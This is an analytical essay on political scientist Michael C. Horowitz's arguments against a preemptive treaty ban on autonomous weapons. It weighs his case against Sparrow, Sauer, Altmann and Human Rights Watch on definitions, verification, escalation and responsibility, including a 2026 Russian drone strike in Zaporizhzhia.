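# Michael C. Horowitz's case against a preemptive ban on autonomous weapons

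## Autonomous weapons, the call for a ban, and Horowitz's part in the debate

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can select and attack targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Since 2012, human rights organisations have asked governments to outlaw such weapons by treaty before armed forces use them widely, which campaigners call a preemptive ban. Michael C. Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, has criticised the idea since 2014, more firmly at some times than at others. Between 2022 and 2024 he worked at the Pentagon, where his office rewrote Directive 3000.09, the US military's policy on autonomy in weapons.

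### Three kinds of weapon

The usual definitions come from the glossary of the US Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), where the kinds of weapon differ in how much a person has decided before the weapon strikes.

An autonomous weapon system is one that can "select and engage targets without further intervention" from its operator after someone has switched it on. A human-supervised autonomous weapon (called "operator-supervised" in the 2023 text) works the same way, except that a person can stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. Semi-autonomous weapons, which include most guided missiles, attack only the target or particular group of targets that a person has already chosen.

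The Phalanx, a large Gatling gun that the US Navy has used to protect its ships since 1980, is a supervised weapon of this sort. Normally a sailor controls it directly. Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that if more missiles or aircraft come in than a person can track, the operator can switch on an automatic mode and the gun engages them by itself. An override switch stops it. The AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile, is semi-autonomous. The pilot decides to fire based on long-range radar data, usually without seeing the target, and the missile then homes in with its own radar. Israel's Harpy is harder to classify. It is a cruise missile that loiters until it detects a certain type of radar and then destroys it, and Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, thought it was arguably already a fully autonomous weapon.

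Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on what counts as a "specific target group". The Pentagon's examples are a particular formation of enemy tanks or flight of aircraft. A model of tank does not qualify. So a missile that a crew fires at one column of tanks is semi-autonomous, but the same missile would be autonomous if it were sent to look for any tank of that model.

A person flies an ordinary armed drone from a distance and decides when to fire, so it is not an autonomous weapon. Horowitz and his frequent co-author Paul Scharre made that point in *The Morality of Robotic War* (The New York Times, 2015). They also counted more than 30 countries with automated defences that choose and engage incoming rockets and missiles under human supervision. In a March 2026 interview for Schneider's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz said about 40 militaries had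 deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s.

Diplomats at the United Nations use the term "lethal autonomous weapon systems", or LAWS, while campaigners prefer "fully autonomous weapons" and, for headlines, "killer robots". Horowitz wrote in 2016 that non-governmental groups had generally adopted definitions close to the Pentagon's. The definitions do share the basic idea of a machine that selects and engages targets, but the Pentagon and the campaigners attach different conditions to it, and the campaigners' wording has changed over the years.

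### The call for a ban

On 19 November 2012 Human Rights Watch (2012) released *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. It concerned weapons that did not yet exist, machines able to choose and fire on targets without human intervention. Its researchers objected that such machines would lack the human qualities that restrain soldiers from killing civilians, and that the difficulty of holding anyone to account for the harm would weaken the law's power to deter it. They wanted a treaty to "absolutely prohibit the development, production, and use of fully autonomous weapons", as AFP quoted them in The Express Tribune's *Ban 'killer robots,' rights group urges* (2012).

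In the same month, the United States issued the first version of Directive 3000.09. *The Need for New Law to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons*, by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, says this made it the first country with a public policy on these weapons. In April 2013 a group of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now called Stop Killer Robots, to seek a preemptive ban. Human Rights Watch coordinated the coalition, which had more than 50 member organisations two years later.

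In 1995, governments agreed to a protocol that preemptively banned lasers designed to blind. Human Rights Watch (2013), which had worked on the protocol, cited it as proof that states could prohibit a weapon before anyone had fielded or used it.

Scientists joined the call for a ban in July 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter. Its signers, who included Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, asked for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control" (quoted in *Autonomous weapons, civilian safety, and regulation versus prohibition*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists). More than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers had signed by the time Sauer wrote *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* (2016), and they particularly feared an arms race in military AI.

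The letter proposed a narrower ban than Human Rights Watch had. The word "offensive" would seem to exempt a ship's defensive gun like the Phalanx, and "beyond meaningful human control" based the ban on human control, whereas the 2012 demand was based on a machine's ability to act alone. Campaigners adopted the same standard. In a 2016 report that answered 16 objections to a ban, Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic described the weapons at issue as ones that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control over individual attacks. They still insisted on an absolute prohibition and argued that no alternative would meet all of their concerns.

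By 2023 campaigners had changed their request. In its review of the new Pentagon directive, Human Rights Watch (2023) urged Washington to work for a treaty that "prohibits and regulates" autonomous weapons, under which some could remain legal subject to rules. Horowitz's articles of 2014 and 2015 respond to the older and simpler demand for an absolute ban, so their arguments may have less force against what campaigners want now.

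### The talks in Geneva

Most of the diplomacy has happened under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. One protocol bans blinding lasers, and campaigners hoped to add another banning autonomous weapons. The member states held their first talks on autonomous weapons in May 2014, which Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler (2014) recorded in *Autonomous Weapon Systems at the United Nations*. Ninety countries attended the April 2015 round. After three informal meetings, the states set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which Human Rights Watch had asked for as the first step towards a ban.

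The CCW works by consensus, so a single member state can block a ban that all the others support. Its members include the countries with the largest armed forces and the most advanced weapons programmes, which have the most to give up. Campaigners can take their proposal to another forum where a majority is enough, but a treaty binds only the states that join it, so a ban without the major military powers would not restrict their arsenals.

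Deciding by consensus also favours agreement on broad principles. In 2019 the states agreed that "human responsibility" for decisions on the use of weapons "must be retained", wording that both supporters and opponents of a ban could accept. They had still not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, and CNAS (2021), the Washington think tank where Horowitz and Scharre had worked together, said this was holding the talks back.

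### Horowitz's career

Horowitz earned his doctorate in government at Harvard and joined the University of Pennsylvania in the fall of 2007. He first studied military innovation. His book *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) explains why some armed forces adopt an invention and others do not, largely by its cost and how much an organisation has to change to use it. In *Rules of Engagement*, a profile for Penn's alumni magazine, Krueger traces this interest to Horowitz's time as a graduate student.

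In 2013 Horowitz spent time at the Pentagon on a Council on Foreign Relations fellowship. Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense who later hired him, told Krueger that Horowitz helped draft one of the first Pentagon directives on autonomous weapons then. If Kahl meant Directive 3000.09, the dates fit poorly, because the department issued it in November 2012. Scharre's role is clearer, since he led the Pentagon working group behind that directive from 2009 to 2012, according to the author note to Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *Should 'Killer Robots' Be Banned?*.

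Horowitz and Scharre announced their Ethical Autonomy Project in *Are “precision-guided munitions” really “killer robots”?* (2014). They directed the project together at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), with money from the MacArthur Foundation. Much of Horowitz's early writing on autonomous weapons came out of it, and much of that was meant for diplomats. A working paper of February 2015, *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, dealt with terms. In March, *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) tried to give a usable definition of the campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control". It set out three requirements: the operator makes an informed and conscious decision to use the weapon, knows enough about the target, weapon and circumstances to be sure that the attack is lawful, and is properly trained to use a weapon designed and tested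 for effective control. In April, Horowitz, Scharre and their colleague Kelley Sayler produced *Autonomous Weapons at the UN* (2015), a short primer for UN delegates. The New York Times article followed in May.

Horowitz published two papers as sole author in 2016, a survey of American opinion and the essay on ethics. His 2019 work, summarised in GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, turned to how faster weapons under looser human control would affect arms races, deterrence and the risk of escalation. In July 2020 he became director of Perry World House, Penn's centre for global affairs.

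Horowitz left for the Pentagon in April 2022 to lead a new Office of Emerging Capabilities Policy (Perry World House, 2022). The rewritten directive came out in January 2023, and the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy followed in February. The declaration is a non-binding statement that the United States invited other countries to endorse. Krueger credits Horowitz with writing it. In a *Perry World House Q&A*, Horowitz (2024) names it among the highlights of his service but adds that everything one accomplishes in the department, "you do together". In July 2023 he became deputy assistant secretary of defense for force development and emerging capabilities, a post that combined his policy work with defence budget planning (The Daily Pennsylvanian, 2023).

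He returned to Penn in August 2024. Since then he has also been a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, where he directs the defence and national security programme. The consultancy WestExec Advisors lists him as a senior adviser on its page *Michael Horowitz*.

### His position, and how firmly he has put it

Horowitz and Scharre made the case most plainly in The New York Times in 2015. They wrote that the technology of the day did not justify a ban on autonomous weapons, but that governments should start at once to ensure that armed forces use the technology safely and keep human judgment and accountability in the use of force. Writing alone ten years later, Horowitz defended a US policy that prohibits no type of autonomous weapon and requires developers to show that a weapon works and that commanders can use it lawfully. He also doubts that anyone could police a ban. He told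 The Economist that arms control in this field would be "extremely hard to verify using traditional arms-control techniques", a remark that Penn Today's *Autonomous weapons and the new laws of war* repeats.

Horowitz's tone has varied with the occasion. In November 2014 he objected to the breadth of a ban. According to the extract in *Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2014), some activists wanted to prohibit existing precision-guided munitions as well as future robots, and this "would be a mistake". The 2015 article was also conditional, because its judgment rested on the technology of the time and could change as the technology did. He and Scharre devoted a good deal of that article to dangers, including a "flash war" that rival systems might start by accident, and they wrote that "humans should be making decisions about taking human lives".

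Horowitz took no side on a treaty in his academic work of 2016. He had found that public opposition to autonomous weapons weakens when people hear reasons to want them, and the political scientist Charli Carpenter criticised his study. In his reply, *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, he wrote that the paper "does not support or oppose a ban". In the ethics essay of the same year, he weighed arguments on both sides and concluded that people may overstate the worries about self-guiding munitions, but that autonomous aircraft hunting for human targets, or software that plans whole campaigns, would raise more serious ones.

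As an official, Horowitz spoke for the Defense Department. At a public event in January 2024, he said that the directive does not prohibit the development of any system (CSIS, *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy*, 2024). He was describing American policy, so the remark is weak evidence of what he would want from a treaty.

Since leaving office, Horowitz has written more as an advocate of the weapons themselves. In the 2025 article, written for American defence readers, he complains that misunderstandings of the directive slow the US military down. He also argues that autonomous weapons are "increasingly critical" for a war in the Indo-Pacific in which forces could not count on their communications. In February 2026, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, a former student and Pentagon colleague, warned in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that UN efforts towards binding rules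 risked "becoming increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities". CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes that line with some alarm about the absence of any shared rules. A month later, Horowitz told Schneider that the ethical arguments against autonomous weapons are "not that persuasive, frankly", so long as a human remains responsible and accountable for the use of force. He called doubts about whether a given system would work "pretty legitimate".

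## Why Horowitz thinks a categorical ban is impractical

Horowitz (2021), in *An Overview of Autonomy in Weapon Systems and International Negotiations*, listed the conditions under which international agreements on weapons tend to work: the weapon has done demonstrable harm, it has little military use for large or small powers, and the agreement has a clear scope. Autonomous weapons fit these conditions poorly. Hardly any existed yet, so campaigners had little harm to point to. Militaries everywhere were investing in robotics, and the states talking in Geneva could not agree on what an autonomous weapon was.

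### What a ban would cover

The table shows what would happen to four weapons if a treaty banned every weapon that fits the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon system. Three are real, and the fourth is a drone that Horowitz imagined in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* (2016). It looks exactly like the MQ-9 Reaper, an American armed drone, but its software lets it fly around the world, find particular people and fire missiles at them.

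| Weapon | What a person decides | What the weapon does alone | Would the ban cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMRAAM air-to-air missile | Which aircraft to attack | Steers itself to that aircraft | No, it is semi-autonomous |
| Harpy loitering missile | When and where to launch | Searches for a type of radar and destroys it | Probably |
| Phalanx gun in automatic mode | When to switch the mode on or off | Picks out and shoots incoming missiles and aircraft | Yes, although a person supervises |
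| Imagined self-directing Reaper | Whom to hunt | Finds the people and decides when to fire | Yes, on Horowitz's reading |

A categorical ban would cover Phalanx-type close-in guns, and it would also cover the AMRAAM missile unless "select" refers only to the pilot's choice before launch. Both weapons have been in service for decades. More than two dozen militaries use such guns, and Horowitz wrote that the guns had met no opposition. He pointed out that if a homing missile also selects a target when its own radar finds one, autonomous weapons have existed since the Second World War.

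Even the imagined Reaper drone is somewhat hard to classify. If an operator names one man and the drone spends a week looking for him, a person has selected the target. Read literally, the Pentagon's definition would make that drone semi-autonomous, but Horowitz counted it as an autonomous weapon.

Newer weapons are even harder to classify as autonomous or not. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks. Twenty minutes later, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether a drone that now hunts them one by one is still attacking the group the commander chose. The article also describes the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. It can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but in practice an operator makes the final decision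 to attack. New orders could turn it into an autonomous weapon without any change to the hardware.

In 2016, Horowitz divided autonomous weapons into munitions, platforms and operational planning systems. A person still fires an autonomous munition at something for a reason. The Harpy, one such munition, will destroy a radar on a school roof as readily as one on a military base. Horowitz conceded that this was a problem, but the Harpy's behaviour is simple and predictable. He was less sure about future missiles that could loiter for days and travel around the world.

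A platform is a ship or aircraft that carries munitions and chooses when to fire them. It takes over more of the job of distinguishing lawful targets from unlawful ones, and it can fail in more ways. Horowitz thought such a platform might be acceptable in a confined and clearly marked war zone. He worried much more about drones that patrol in search of insurgents.

An operational planning system would estimate the odds of winning, plan the attack and direct other forces to carry it out. Its choices could follow logically from its programming and still surprise the people acting on them, and the consequences would be on the scale of a campaign. Horowitz also feared that people would stop feeling responsible for the deaths. A categorical ban would apply the same rule to this kind of system as to a missile only slightly more advanced than existing ones.

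In 2016 Horowitz thought planning systems were far beyond the existing technology, but they now worry him more. In a podcast interview, Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), he was fairly relaxed about autonomous aircraft flying missions that people had set for them. He said people really fear a commander who lets an algorithm run a large war, matching targets to sensors and weapons. He told Schneider that the more important risk lay with tools such as the Maven Smart System, a dashboard that gathers intelligence for senior commanders and may recommend increasingly specific courses of action. Commanders might trust it more than they should.

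Horowitz and Lauren Kahn stressed in October 2026, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, that such tools are not weapons. The tools help people choose targets before anyone decides which weapon to use. A well-drafted treaty on autonomous weapons could therefore still fail to cover the use of AI that Horowitz now finds most dangerous.

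Horowitz and Kahn mainly argue in that article that autonomy is a matter of degree. How far a weapon selects and engages targets on its own depends on its technology and on how people choose to use it. They trace the gradual change from a light-chasing "electric dog" of 1916, whose inventor promised that it would guide torpedoes, through the Norden bombsight of the Second World War and the guided bombs of Vietnam, to the Patriot missile system and the Phalanx in the 1980s. There is no obvious point in that history at which weapons became autonomous.

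They also blamed loose terms for part of the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude. The two fell out in February 2026, partly over the use of Claude in "fully autonomous weapons". Horowitz told Schneider that he agreed with the company's position, which he took to be that large language models are not ready for such weapons. He added that the Pentagon wasn't trying to use them that way. A weapon that must work without a data link can't rely on a model running in a distant data centre. But he disliked the phrase "fully autonomous weapons", "because nobody knows what they mean". The Pentagon's own term doesn't include "fully", and one reader may picture a cruise missile while another pictures the Terminator. The episode shows how much confusion the words can cause, but it is weaker evidence about treaties, because their drafters can define their terms.

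Frank Sauer, a political scientist at the Bundeswehr University in Munich who supports a ban, thinks a treaty could exempt defences that protect life by shooting only at incoming munitions. He distinguishes automatic weapons from autonomous ones. The Phalanx gun is automatic because it sits on a ship, repeats a pre-programmed action in a fairly controlled setting, and fires at objects. An autonomous weapon would roam in open, changing surroundings and attack many kinds of target. Sauer admits that the distinction is artificial and leaves a grey area, such as systems that automatically fire back at the source of an attack. The Phalanx doesn't fit his exemption neatly, since in automatic mode it also shoots at aircraft, which may have crews.

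Sauer and the physicist Jürgen Altmann give a better answer in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), where they propose to prohibit a military practice rather than a technology. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers does this by protecting soldiers' eyes while allowing every other military use of lasers. A similar rule for autonomous weapons would forbid letting a machine select and attack targets without meaningful human control, so whether the Altius was legal would depend on how its owner used it. Sauer's *Stepping back from the brink* (2021) also calls for a binding duty to keep meaningful human control. States would not need a list of banned weapons, but they would have to agree on what "meaningful" requires.

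Horowitz's argument therefore works well against a ban that copies the Pentagon's definition, but less well against a ban on a practice with some exemptions. The fact that autonomy comes in degrees doesn't by itself rule out a ban, since speed also comes in degrees and there are speed limits. The Pentagon's directive also sorts weapons into classes along the same spectrum. Negotiators would still have to decide the hard case of the Harpy, perhaps by allowing autonomous attacks on equipment but not on people. Sauer mentions that compromise as a possible outcome short of a ban.

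### What a ban would give up

Sauer concedes that autonomy has more military value than blinding lasers had, which limits the comparison. Horowitz goes further and suggests that a ban could lead to more civilian deaths.

In 2016 Horowitz wrote that soldiers kill unnecessarily because of rage, revenge and fatigue. Autonomous weapons don't get tired and presumably have no emotions, so he wrote that they would almost certainly shoot more accurately and "discriminate perfectly according to their programming". He called this a theoretical benefit. A weapon that could recognise that a radar was on a hospital roof could also be an improvement on the Harpy, which can't do this.

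By 2026 he had more examples, including a loitering munition, which he described to Schneider, that compares each object it detects with images of Russian tanks until it finds a match. Some Ukrainian drones can finish the last kilometre of an attack by themselves when Russian jamming cuts the link to the pilot. His main evidence, though, was historical. The area bombing of the Second World War needed huge quantities of bombs and killed great numbers of people, while today's guided weapons are more accurate and generally make civilian casualties less likely.

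That history supports a narrower claim than Horowitz needs. Guided weapons show that a machine can hit a target a person has chosen, but they are little evidence of whether a machine chooses well. Horowitz offers no figures comparing how often autonomous weapons and human operators attack the wrong target, and he acknowledged in 2016 that "convincing evidence is difficult to gather" for weapons that mostly did not exist. The phrase about programming also obscures the difficulty, because accurate guidance doesn't help if the software mistakes a tractor for a tank. Sauer doubts that software will be able to weigh the danger to civilians against the military gain in the foreseeable future, as the laws of war require.

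A remotely piloted drone is already precise, and a person chooses its targets, so autonomy mainly adds speed and the ability to keep fighting when the enemy jams communications. Armed forces have good reason to want both, but neither makes an attack safer for civilians. Greater precision could also go with more attacks. Altmann and Sauer argue that weapons that keep soldiers out of danger make it politically easier to use force, and Horowitz noted the same fear in 2016.

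Horowitz also claims that armed forces will keep bad autonomous weapons off the battlefield without a treaty. "Nobody wants their weapons to work more than militaries," he told Schneider, because commanders and operators may die if the weapons fail. Horowitz (2026) offers some support for this in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, writing that modern militaries test their systems strictly, and that fear of being unable to fully validate AI in critical systems has been a key obstacle to its adoption by the US military.

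This is mostly an argument from incentives, and his own work contains reasons to doubt it. An army may want reliable weapons and still buy unreliable ones. In 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down allied aircraft, and nobody was held personally accountable for the malfunction. In the 2026 article he describes "hype periods" early in a technology's life, when people believe it works better than it does. He also told the Texas National Security Review that, in a study he did with Kahn on trust in algorithms, people who knew nothing about AI tended to distrust it, those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and those who knew more judged it more accurately.

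Armies also differ in how reliable they expect their weapons to be. Horowitz said he was not very worried about an unreliable drone swarm in American hands but conceded that "maybe there are militaries we should worry about". Altmann and Sauer think crude autonomous weapons are within reach of poorer states and terrorist groups, who may not care much about reliability. A treaty wouldn't stop terrorists either, but these differences weaken the argument that self-interest makes a treaty unnecessary.

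### Checking whether anyone complies

Inspectors can count missiles and measure bombers, but autonomy is harder to verify because it lies mostly in software. A drone that waits for a person's permission to fire may look identical to one that doesn't, and Altmann and Sauer say the difference could be a single checkbox on a screen. No government would want foreigners reading the code that runs its weapons. Even if one agreed, it could switch the autonomous mode off for the inspection and restore it within minutes afterward. Altmann and Sauer advocate a ban, but they share Horowitz's doubt that anyone could police one and explain the reasons more fully than he does.

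Altmann and Sauer propose that each relevant weapon carry a "glass box", a secure recorder of the sensor data and commands that pass between the weapon and its operators. If other states suspected a violation after an attack, the accused government would give the encrypted records to an international monitoring body, which could check whether a person had controlled the selection of the target and the attack.

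The scheme would avoid opening up the software, but it relies heavily on the suspected government's cooperation. A government that had broken the treaty could say that the record was lost. With a weapon like the Harpy, which destroys itself along with its target, that might even be true unless a copy existed elsewhere. Someone would also first have to notice that an attack looked suspicious. Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that verification would be difficult, but argue that a full ban might be valuable enough for governments to put substantial money into the problem. This is more a hope than a plan, though it shows that a ban may still be possible to verify when traditional inspection methods fail.

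### Speed, and two opposite conclusions

If nobody can check whether countries are obeying a ban, each side may suspect the other of cheating, and the slower side could suffer severely. Horowitz discussed this competition in *When Speed Kills*, his 2019 article on faster weapons under looser human control. He added that it was complicated because nobody knew how capable the weapons would become and rivals could not see into each other's programming.

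Grauer (2020) summarises Horowitz's conclusions in *Article Review 137*. Uncertainty about autonomous weapons makes a treaty harder to write, because states would have to set binding limits on weapons they don't yet understand. It could also start an arms race if fear of a rival's progress outweighs officers' reluctance to field unproven weapons. Horowitz thought this unlikely in the short term and was less sure about the long term. In a crisis, the weapons' speed could tempt a state to strike first, but the state might also hold back because it could not trust its own weapons or know how the enemy's were programmed to respond.

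Horowitz takes the danger seriously. According to *Risky Business*, from the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, he thinks autonomy in conventional forces might pose a "large risk" to stability in a crisis, since fighting at machine speed can also mean losing faster. In *A Stable Nuclear Future*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) warned that this speed, together with people's tendency to trust machines too much, could increase the risk of unintended escalation.

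In 2026 Horowitz argued that the most exposed countries would be those, such as North Korea, that cannot be sure their nuclear forces would survive an attack. A country with that assurance has time to think, because it can always retaliate, but one without it might fear that a fast conventional attack would kill its leaders before they could give an order. It could respond by preparing to launch on the first warning or by giving local commanders authority to fire in advance. Horowitz acknowledges that there is no empirical evidence yet to settle how AI will affect nuclear stability, so his argument rests on deterrence theory.

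In their short essay *Speed Kills*, Altmann and Sauer (2016) start from much the same fear and conclude that states should ban the weapons. They imagine two hostile swarms close together during a crisis. Either could destroy the other in seconds, so each needs software that reacts at once. A sensor mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, one swarm "counterattacks", and the other responds to what is now a real attack. Nobody could have tested for this beforehand, because it depends on how two secret programs interact.

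Their longer article supports the story with civilian cases. In April 2011, two sellers' pricing programs reacted to each other on Amazon until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. In the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010, automatic circuit breakers halted the fall. Rival armies, unlike markets, have no authority that can impose such breakers. During the Cold War, people served as the check. They had ten to thirty minutes to verify a warning of incoming ballistic missiles, and several times they found that the warning was false. The analogy is suggestive, but pricing programs don't go through military testing, and nobody has seen two autonomous swarms fight by accident.

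Altmann and Sauer also cite competitive pressure as an argument for a treaty. They quote Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, who said in 2016 that the United States would not delegate lethal decisions to machines except where events outpaced human reactions, but might have to reconsider if a rival did. They take this to show that a state's restraint won't last unless its rivals are bound too. They think a code of conduct would do nothing about speed, and they prefer a ban to the smaller measures Horowitz favours.

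Altmann and Sauer reject as unrealistic an agreement among the leading powers to limit encounters between swarms and keep autonomous weapons away from nuclear forces, because those powers would lose too much military capability. They would lose even more under a complete ban, so the same objection applies to it more strongly. Altmann and Sauer can reply that a ban also brings legal and ethical benefits that the narrower deal lacks, but these are unlikely to persuade a government that would refuse the narrower deal on military grounds.

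In 2016, advocates of a ban could write of autonomous weapons that "no one has them – yet", and their case for acting early depended on it. Since then, Ukraine has fielded drones that can complete an attack alone. According to Ukrainian intelligence cited by Just Security, Russia deployed the V2U in February 2025, a loitering munition that can reportedly find, choose and strike targets without an operator. A ban would now require states at war to give up weapons they are using, which is much harder than forgoing weapons nobody has. However, Altmann and Sauer predicted roughly this race if there were no ban.

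## The moral case for a ban, and Horowitz's replies

Many people who want a ban think it is wrong to let a machine choose whom to kill. They would want a ban even if autonomous weapons were accurate and inspectors could easily police a treaty.

### Who answers for what the machine does

In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) gave the best-known version of the argument about responsibility. He asked whom we should hold responsible when an autonomous weapon does something that would normally count as a war crime. The designers built the machine to make its own choices, so they do not control what it chooses. The officer who ordered its use did not make the choice either, and nobody can punish the machine that did. Sparrow grants that an army could insist on blaming the officer anyway, but says officers would then sometimes be "held entirely responsible for actions over which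 they had no control". Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, calls this passage the classic statement of the "responsibility gap". Sparrow also holds that an army fights justly only if someone can answer for the deaths it causes, and he concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

His argument depends on the machine being fairly advanced and independent enough that its choices are no longer really the officer's, so it applies poorly to a weapon as simple as the Harpy.

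Human Rights Watch reached a similar conclusion in 2016 through criminal law, and its argument also applies to simpler machines. A crime requires both an act and a guilty state of mind, often intent. A robot has no state of mind, and the commander who sent it may not have ordered or intended the killing. The law also punishes commanders for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. But a robot can't commit a crime in this sense. Its commander may also have had no reason to expect the attack, and no way to stop it once communications failed.

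Victims could try to sue instead. In the United States the government is presumptively immune from such suits, and a contractor that built the weapon to government specifications usually is too. A no-fault fund could pay families without requiring proof of a defect. Human Rights Watch doubts that many governments would set one up, and says money alone would not establish who did wrong.

Horowitz replied in his 2016 ethics essay that part of the problem is "imagining LAWS as agents, rather than tools". Whoever fires the weapon must make sure, as with any other weapon, that it will behave acceptably, as far as anyone can predict. Armies would have to train people to understand the weapons and to feel personally accountable for using them. They could also adopt a formal rule that a commander is responsible for a robot's war crimes, much as commanders are now responsible for war crimes by their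 units.

Horowitz wrote that blaming the commander under that rule was "arguably not" fair if the robot malfunctioned through no fault of the commander. He added that the rule would still give commanders a strong incentive to use the weapon only when they were confident in it. He also asked why autonomous weapons should meet a higher standard than existing ones, given that nobody was held personally accountable for the Patriot battery's mistakes in 2003.

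This reply combines two ideas that don't fit together well. If the weapon is a tool, the commander resembles a gunner, who is responsible for the decision to fire. But the rule about units exists because soldiers, unlike tools, can commit crimes of their own. The comparison with a gunner is stronger. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) defends a version of it against Sparrow, on the grounds that the commander chose whether to activate the weapon and so had the kind of control that blame requires. Someone who sends a poorly understood weapon into a town has acted recklessly, regardless of what the weapon then does.

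A careful commander's well-tested weapon may still kill civilians. Horowitz would consider blaming the commander even then, to encourage commanders to take care. Sparrow predicted this outcome and thought it unfair. Courts often make people pay compensation for harm that was not their fault, but sending them to prison for it is much harder to justify. The alternative is to accept that no one will be criminally responsible for some of these deaths, as already happens when ordinary weapons fail. Horowitz seems willing to accept this, but Sparrow is not, because he thinks a machine's choice to kill differs from an accident.

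### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. One exploded nearby and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The New York Times reported in August that an experimental AI system had guided that drone without a human operator. According to *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026), experts believed these were the first people Russia had killed without a human in the loop.

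Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's report, sets out the evidence. The drone flew in a group of about six, which transmitted no radio signals and carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Inside them, investigators found Nvidia minicomputers that cost a few hundred dollars each. The one in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, so Ukrainian experts could see the terrain images it used for navigation and code showing what kinds of target it had learned to attack.

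Investigators think people programmed the drone to fly to the gas station and left the software to pick the final target there, probably propane tanks. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone failed to get around a building near the station and blew up before reaching the tanks.

The evidence that the drone was autonomous is fairly strong, but it comes mainly from one side in the war. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters the wreckage of two similar drones, but the article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians.

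León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, who wants a binding treaty, treats the strike as an example of the responsibility gap. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, he asks, "Who intended those deaths?" and argues that the operators selected "a target category, not a victim" (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026). International criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, so he thinks prosecutors are unlikely to charge a commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody is watching. He rejects the view that existing law makes commanders liable, because no one can verify what a drone saw or targeted after it flew without a data link.

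According to both press accounts, however, the operators had chosen a particular gas station in a city, so Horowitz's reply works fairly well here. Someone decided to send an experimental weapon to a place where civilians were likely to be, with no link to call it off. The drone crashed before it reached the propane tanks its software had chosen, so that choice didn't kill anyone. Prosecutors would have much the same trouble proving intent if an ordinary rocket had fallen short.

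Autonomy still made a difference. A pilot watching through the camera might have noticed people sheltering and turned away, and a pilot who flew on anyway would be an obvious suspect. Investigators learned a good deal from the unencrypted computer, but its terrain images and list of target types don't show what the camera picked up in the last few seconds.

### Whether a machine may decide to kill

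Castellanos-Jankiewicz also describes an attack about two years earlier, in which ten Ukrainian drones dived into a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two combatants. He thinks they were probably the first people killed by autonomous drones. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". This attack leaves little responsibility gap, because the people who launched the drones knew what would happen. Critics who argue from human dignity would still object, because nobody decided that these particular soldiers should die.

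The philosopher Peter Asaro wrote, in a line Horowitz quotes, that "justice itself cannot be delegated to automated processes". On this view, anyone who is killed has a right to be killed by someone who chose to do it. Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that machines "lack morality and mortality" and so should not have the power of life and death over humans. He added that delegating the decision removes the chance to deliberate when there is time to do so. Heyns considered this objection overriding, because if the weapons are morally unacceptable, no level of technical competence can justify using them.

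Human Rights Watch adds a more practical argument. Most people strongly resist killing, and compassion can lead a soldier to spare someone the law would allow them to shoot. Even hardened troops sometimes refuse to fire on their own people, but a dictator with autonomous weapons would not face that risk. These claims are about consequences, so evidence could count against them. Horowitz points out that emotion also drives some soldiers to kill needlessly. Asaro's and Heyns's argument does not depend on whether emotion restrains soldiers more than it provokes them.

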